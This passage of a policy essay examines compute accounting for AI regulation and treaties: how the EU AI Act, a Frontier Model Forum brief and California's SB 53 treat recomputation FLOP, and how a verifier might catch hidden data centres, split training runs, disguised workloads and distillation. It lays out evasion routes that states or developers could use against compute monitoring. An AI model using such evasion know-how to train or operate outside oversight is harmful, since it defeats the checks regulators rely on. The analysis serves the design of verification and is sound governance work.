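Scher and Thiergart estimate that compute accounting would take less than a year. That seems too short for any version that relies on these instruments and has to withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues think provers could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until research advances.

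Secure on-chip meters are probably the furthest from deployment. Ansari says they still need research and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that schedule, a verifier would wait five and a half to eight years, and some older chips would still have no meter.

Network taps could be ready sooner because they work with existing chips. The Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be relatively cheap. But their software simulation handled only 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Specialised hardware can already do similar filtering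 at that speed, though nobody has tested the complete design against determined attackers.

Less secure tools may be good enough when the suspected party doesn't control the hardware. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, and a cloud company could add telemetry to check what its customers are running. Two rival states could not rely on either, because each would be inspecting machines the other controls. For them, taps and reruns on inference clusters look like the most realistic first step. For large training runs, inspectors would still have to estimate how much the chips recomputed.

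## Which FLOP count do laws and reporting standards ask for?

The two most detailed public standards for reporting training compute, one from the European Commission and one from an industry group, both exclude repeated operations. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore refers in practice to model FLOP, although the Act doesn't mention recomputation. US rules mostly don't specify whether repeated operations count. Meters and chip counters measure hardware FLOP, so a regulator who used them to check a company's report would be measuring something different from what the company had to report.

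### The EU's threshold

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned.

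Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage, says that cumulative compute includes activities meant to make the model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable, so this wording suggests leaving it out of the count but doesn't settle the matter.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) lists types of compute that providers need not count, including "recomputation of activations to save memory". Without this exemption, providers would probably have to count hardware FLOP, because the annex's general rule is to include any compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights, and chips use recomputed activations to calculate the gradients for those updates.

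"Need not" also lets providers choose whether to count repeated operations, so two companies could follow the guidelines and still report different totals for identical runs. The exemption covers only cumulative compute, the measure used for the 10^25 threshold. The annex doesn't specify whether repeated operations count towards the lower threshold that helps decide whether a model is general-purpose.

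The Commission says on its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it made its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, not how providers count compute.

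### The industry standard

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, takes a firmer position in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute: "Recomputations should not be included". According to the brief, the added operations only recreate information the chips could have stored, so they don't make the model more capable.

The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Full recomputation adds 33 percent, so a count that included it would be well outside this tolerance.

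But the Forum also allows a rougher method, which multiplies the chip-days used by the chip's peak speed. That total includes repeated operations and time the arithmetic circuits spent waiting for data. The Forum considers this method less precise than a formula based on the model's design, but useful for a first assessment.

### US rules

US rules have generally used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but several never took effect or have since been dropped. The 2023 executive order is no longer in force. Casper and colleagues note that the government has also rescinded a 2025 rule on exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024.

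California later passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention recomputation, but it refers to the computing power used in training, so a literal reading could include every operation the chips performed. A developer that used full recomputation for a run of between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 model FLOP could reasonably be unsure whether the law applied.

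### A run near the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24 model FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. With full recomputation, the chips perform 1.07 × 10^25 operations, which is above it.

The Commission lets providers calculate the total from the model's design or from the hardware. The hardware formula is

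training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The annex doesn't say whether utilisation means MFU or HFU. If the run used 5.56 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, its MFU was 40 percent and its HFU was 53.3 percent. The formula gives 8 × 10^24 with MFU and 1.07 × 10^25 with HFU. The hardware formula therefore counts hardware FLOP only if utilisation means HFU.

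| Counting method | Result for this run | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP, as the Commission allows and the Forum recommends | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware FLOP | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the two | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Chip time × peak speed, the Forum's rough method | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The European Commission also allows a margin of error of 30 percent of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP would meet this standard even if the true figure were as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. In the example, the hardware count is 33 percent higher than the model FLOP, so it is just outside the margin. If a provider reported the hardware count by mistake, it would be within the margin, because the model FLOP are 25 percent lower than that count.

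Generating synthetic data could still bring the run up to the threshold. The Commission requires providers to count the forward passes that generate synthetic data if the data isn't public, including data they later discard. If the company used a 100-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept only one trillion for training, it would have to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to exactly 10^25 FLOP.

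### The Joint Research Centre study

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a study of these questions by outside experts, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025). It describes the same two approaches as the guidelines. The hardware-based estimate uses the formula above, and the parameter-based estimate uses the usual six operations per active parameter per token.

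The Commission lets providers choose between these approaches, but Erben and colleagues would require both and compare an average of the two results with the threshold. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, √(a × b), while the suggested guidance in its annex recommends the harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b). The choice makes little difference. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times.

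The factor of 1.4 is the average difference between the two kinds of estimate across 23 models for which the research group Epoch AI had both. The standard deviation was 0.68. The study doesn't establish that recomputation caused the difference, although full recomputation would produce a similar factor of 1.33. Epoch AI never mentions recomputation in the study or says which estimate was usually higher, and the spread is so wide that several causes are probably involved.

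Erben and colleagues discuss other sources of error. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25. They also mention that chip drivers, compilers and hardware instruction sets can affect the number of operations.

The study is unclear about whether its hardware-based formula counts repeated operations. It describes utilisation as MFU, which excludes them, but also states that hardware-based estimates typically capture all computation.

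Erben and colleagues want regulators to check the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates against each other. But developers usually calculate MFU from parameters and tokens, and putting that figure into the hardware formula just reproduces the parameter-based estimate. The two would agree even if the chips had repeated every forward pass. The check is independent only if utilisation is measured on the chips. In that case, the hardware-based estimate for an honestly reported run with full recomputation would be about a third higher than the parameter-based one.

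### When does a gap suggest cheating?

Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to attribute a discrepancy to fraud. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance, while a smaller gap could lead the regulator to ask for a fuller explanation.

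Recomputation cannot explain a tenfold gap, or even a twofold one in an ordinary run. The tenfold standard therefore protects honest developers well, but it would catch only very large errors. A company could report a parameter-based estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a hardware-based estimate of 8 × 10^25 without exceeding the tenfold limit. A dishonest company could also change both figures so that they matched. Erben and colleagues recognise this weakness and note that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

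They suggest comparing the reports with information from cloud companies or with an estimate based on energy use. Both would reflect hardware FLOP, so the regulator would also need to know how much the developer recomputed.

### Arguments for each count

The main argument for counting model FLOP is that legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Suppose two companies train the same architecture on the same data and get essentially the same model, but one has chips with less memory and has to recompute activations. A threshold in hardware FLOP might cover only the company that recomputes, which would reward companies for buying chips with more memory.

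Model FLOP are also easier to predict. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and Erben and colleagues think this should happen before the main training run begins. By then the provider knows the planned number of parameters and tokens, but it may still change its recomputation settings to fit the run into memory.

Outsiders can estimate hardware FLOP without learning a model's design or the size of its training dataset, which is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes an experiment in which a program estimated training FLOP from power draw, memory use and traffic between chips, with a median error of 10.4 percent. The error rose to about 25 percent when the experimenter tried to deceive the program, and in the worst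 case the estimate was 41 percent too low.

Casper and colleagues favour a broad count for a different reason. They argue that under narrow definitions, developers will be tempted to move work into categories the law doesn't count, and they criticise the exclusion of recomputation for this reason. Under the seven principles of their proposed standard, developers would count everything they spend in developing the final system, except existing free resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They could use reasonable estimates, but would have to itemise and justify them in an auditable report. Governments would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and would regularly update the thresholds and the standards.

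Their argument seems weaker for recomputation than for other exclusions, because a developer can't make a model more capable by repeating the same operations. The main risk is that a developer could hide other training by labelling it as recomputation, up to 2.67 × 10^24 FLOP in the example near the threshold. Itemised reports would make that harder, even if the threshold itself used model FLOP.

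Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is a more serious problem. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million training budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of a teacher model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that distillation can improve a model more per FLOP than the usual counts suggest. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with including teacher models, but the final guidelines exempt the compute used to train those models.

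Which activities are counted can change a total far more than whether recomputation is counted. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues, who would count both. Leaving out the self-play would reduce the total more than 500-fold, while leaving out full recomputation reduces a training run's total by a quarter.

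### Why a treaty needs a more precise count

A reporting threshold can tolerate substantial error because crossing it only leads to more scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using thresholds to identify models that might be risky, which regulators would then examine through evaluations and risk assessments. If a counting error puts a model just below the EU threshold, the Commission can still classify it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The regulator also knows the model exists and can ask the provider for more information.

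Compute accounting under a treaty has to rule out the existence of a prohibited model that the verifier may never see. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. For the earlier cluster of 20,000 chips, that would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, enough to hide two prohibited runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Even the Forum's 5 percent tolerance would be too loose for the fleet of a million chips, because a prover could hide 19 such runs within it. Errors in company reports may partly cancel out across many honest developers, but a treaty verifier has to assume that a dishonest prover would use the whole margin in its own favour.

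MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists external verification as an advantage of FLOP thresholds, because inspectors can monitor AI chips. Inspectors would measure hardware FLOP, so if a treaty copied the Commission's definition, they would have to check those measurements against a limit set in model FLOP. The treaty could keep that limit and require provers to declare both counts for every run, but the verifier would still have to confirm how much the chips had recomputed.

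## What could be missed even if the accounts balance?

Accounts can balance and still be wrong if the prover has chips that the verifier doesn't know about, or declares work that never ran. The verifier cannot tell even from correct accounts whether permitted jobs helped build a prohibited model, or whether every run below the limit was harmless. More precise measurement would not change that, so the verifier also needs carefully written rules and other kinds of evidence.

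### Hidden data centres

A hidden site could carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP and still be smaller than the sites that satellites reliably reveal. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, data centres that nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100 chips' worth of computing power. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on such a small building. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

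According to the paper, an actively concealed site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. The times below assume a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50 percent utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time for a run of 10^25 FLOP | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 6.3 years | Almost nothing, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |
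| 1,000 | 1 MW | 231 days | Air-cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 23 days | Large cooling plant, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.3 days | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |

The run in the earlier example needs about 2,570 chips for 90 days. They would draw roughly 2.6 megawatts, which is low enough that the run could take place at a hidden site even if the accounts for all known chips were perfect. A higher limit would make hidden sites much less of a problem, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 257,000 chips for the same 90 days.

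Sales records give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The paper acknowledges that its figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

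New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make nearly all of them and their main components. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would mainly have to search for chips sold before the agreement, which could still be hard. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that smuggled chips may have no sales records, that governments might stockpile chips before a ban, and that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

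### Splitting a large run into smaller ones

Compute structuring means dividing a training run into smaller jobs so that each stays below a reporting threshold. The name comes from finance, where money launderers split large payments for the same reason. If a customer spreads the jobs over several accounts or cloud companies, and each company looks only at its own records, nobody sees the whole run.

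In a treaty, the verifier already adds up the unexplained remainders from all sites, so a prover gains nothing by splitting undeclared work among sites, but splitting declared work could still evade the limit. Suppose a prover declares ten genuine runs of 10^24 FLOP, each of which continues training the model from the previous one. The accounts balance and no single run exceeds the limit, but the final model has had 10^25 FLOP of training. The verifier can prevent this by requiring each run to start either from random weights or from a declared model, whose training compute then counts towards the new total.

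*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for cloud companies. Each company first flags any job that might be training, using a threshold well below the legal one, such as 10^24 FLOP for a limit of 10^26. An algorithm then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that run one after another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the limit, an inspector investigates.

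They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies check their customers' identities, and that they share records of large jobs. It is meant to delay a violator by years, so that the resulting model would be out of date. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated that a customer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold, which would be hard to arrange unnoticed.

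Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method depends on each cloud company recognising training on its own chips, and their experiments with disguised workloads show that this is not always possible. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between them. Some training methods already reduce communication about 500-fold, but the tests Seferis and Fist cite used only four servers with eight chips each.

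That exception has become more important. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers splitting a run across providers significantly more feasible than before, though it is unsure how likely anyone is to try it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may soon be able to train at frontier scale without a large data centre. Seferis and Fist's conclusion therefore seems reasonable for honest cloud companies that share their records, but it doesn't apply to a state that owns the data centres and wants to hide a run.

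### Permitted work that helps to build a prohibited model

An agreement might limit training but allow unlimited inference. The two are hard to separate because inference can produce training data. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Researchers call the generation step a rollout. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers run rollouts on the same software that serves customers.

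Rollouts can take up most of the chips' time. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that they took 84 percent of the total time for a model that writes code and 91 percent for one that solves math problems, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. When the limit was 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can consume 70 percent of computing resources.

Rollouts often account for a smaller share of operations than of chip-hours, because memory speed limits text generation. A model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. If it trains once on every token it generates, rollouts account for a quarter of the operations. If the developer discards nine-tenths of the tokens before training, the rollouts' share rises to 77 percent. Inference's share of a run can therefore differ greatly depending on whether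 the accounts use chip-hours or operations.

Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on updating a model's weights and 8 × 10^24 on generating the answers it learns from. Although the accounts balance in either case, the run exceeds a limit of 10^25 FLOP if the agreement counts both amounts, and is well below it if the agreement counts only the weight updates.

Counting rollouts would close this gap only if the verifier could identify them. Rerunning a request can confirm that a model gave a certain answer, but it doesn't reveal whether the prover later used that answer for training. To find out, the verifier would have to compare the data for each training run with records of the prover's inference.

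Distillation creates a similar problem, because it can give a model much of its teacher's ability with little training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be distilled at the same ratio, the copy would need 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could perform in about eight hours. The ratio may differ for frontier models. Distillation also needs a teacher, so it is more useful for spreading existing capabilities than for creating new ones.

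Models can also become more capable without further training if they spend more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it. Barnett thinks if reaching a dangerous level of capability this way takes a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Compute accounting could then be useful if the agreement also limited this kind of inference.

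Because the accounts start on a particular date, they also cannot rule out a dangerous model trained earlier. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state could probably never prove it had deleted every copy. If the model could do AI research, inference alone could help find more efficient training methods.

### Better algorithms make small runs more dangerous

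Developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least training compute that models used to reach various capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. An older, widely cited estimate, based on data up to 2023 and covering only the first stage of training, was about threefold.

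In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold. It calls the evidence poor, because developers often don't publish their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy to show long-term trends. The next table applies this range to a model that now takes 10^25 FLOP to train.

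| Annual reduction in compute | Run needed after one year | Chips needed for 90 days | Run needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,286 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 643 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 257 | 10^23 FLOP | 26 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 51 | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 |

With a tenfold reduction, a remainder just below 10^25 FLOP would be enough for nine such runs after a year. Barnett concludes that the limit would have to fall over time and that inspectors would eventually need to monitor small clusters too. A lower limit would leave less room for error in the accounts and make hidden sites harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore predicts that searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring known chips does.

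Existing proposals set widely different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four limits. The strictest prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Two others set the prohibition at 10^27 FLOP.

Small secret runs may benefit less from this progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI reports from the same research that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. This is encouraging for verification, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

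Restrictions on research could slow the decline too. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. But a government can hide a research group more easily than a data centre, and restrictions on human researchers would do little if AI systems did the research.

Growth in computing power adds to the pressure by leaving less time to detect and answer a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two rival countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. When the pause begins, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months. Each country then needs more monitoring to feel safe, until the cost exceeds what it gains from cooperating.

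In Gan's main example, the agreement ends after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, and on computing power doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the power of newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months, so the real decline might be slower.

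### Is a total enough, or must the verifier record every job?

Cankaya argues that knowing a model's training FLOP, or how compute was split between training and inference, gives a verifier little information about compliance with many rules that governments might want. Cankaya's examples include requiring AI models to reason in text that people can monitor, allowing only approved models to operate, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. An approved model performs the same kinds of operations whether it is writing propaganda or a school lesson. Cankaya would therefore have the prover keep evidence that identifies every forward pass, the hardware that performed it, and the time it ran.

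The argument for recording less is that narrower rules need less evidence. Baker and colleagues explain that if an agreement prohibits only certain kinds of AI development, the verifier doesn't have to confirm what every other job did. It can establish how much compute went to development and examine only that compute. For example, inspectors can tell without seeing any customer requests that the isolated groups of 128 chips described earlier aren't part of a large training run.

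Cankaya's argument is convincing for rules about how people use AI, but a simple limit on training runs doesn't require a record of every forward pass. Reinforcement learning and distillation do weaken the case for relying on totals alone, because the verifier has to know where the training data came from. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed records of training runs and of any inference that supplied their data, and to exclude as much of the remaining inference as possible by isolating the chips. Cankaya asks readers whether recording everything is too ambitious.

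### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal violations that no measurement of known chips would detect. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work alongside the technical checks. All three could help uncover hidden data centres, false declarations and secret uses of declared chips. They need little new technology, so governments could start using them sooner than most technical methods.

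In a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of their employer's claims to the verifier and report any they knew to be false. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a government to silence whistleblowers, and the programme could offer anonymity and financial rewards. In interviews, employees may reveal a violation by accident if their stories don't match. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could agree in advance on which questions the verifier may ask. Intelligence agencies do not need the prover's cooperation, but other countries may be unable to check what the agencies report.

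These methods work best when a violation involves many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^287 = 94 percent

With 20 people it would be only 18 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since a violator would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Automation makes this easier by reducing the number of engineers a secret project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to build the data centres, maintain them and manage the project. They also point out that technical checks make secrecy harder, because a prover must involve more people to defeat them.

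### What to do about an ambiguous finding

A flag from the accounts alone is often weak evidence of cheating. Suppose 1 in 100 provers cheats in a given quarter, and the accounts flag 95 percent of cheaters and 5 percent of honest provers. Among 10,000 provers, the accounts would flag 95 of the 100 cheaters and 495 of the 9,900 honest provers, so only 16 percent of the flagged provers would be cheaters. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, 78 percent of the provers flagged by both would be cheaters.

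Baker and colleagues propose a range of responses that would give the verifier time to gather such evidence. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could first ask the prover for an explanation, as in some arms control agreements. If doubts remained, the verifier could check more samples from the suspicious site or interview more of its staff. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they take a new inventory of a plant's material.

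More intrusive checks would come next. Compliance tests might normally give only a yes or no answer, but the parties could allow them to release more detail. The parties could also let more people examine the prover's declarations directly, starting with the prover's own employees and bringing in outside inspectors only if necessary.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off the suspected clusters. This would stop any violation on those chips during the investigation, but a one-week pause of 20,000 chips would waste about $6.7 million of computing time at $2 per chip-hour, a rate that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. Another option is partial penalties, which would discourage a prover from committing a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to justify a full penalty.

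The response to unclear evidence also affects whether a prover will try to cheat. Cankaya assumes that a state is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

If a prover can plausibly blame every mismatch on a faulty chip or a software error, the expected penalty for cheating falls. But if the verifier treats every error as a violation, false accusations could quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common. The two sides would also have to agree on the stages of disclosure after a failed check. Cankaya asks what these stages could borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons agreements.
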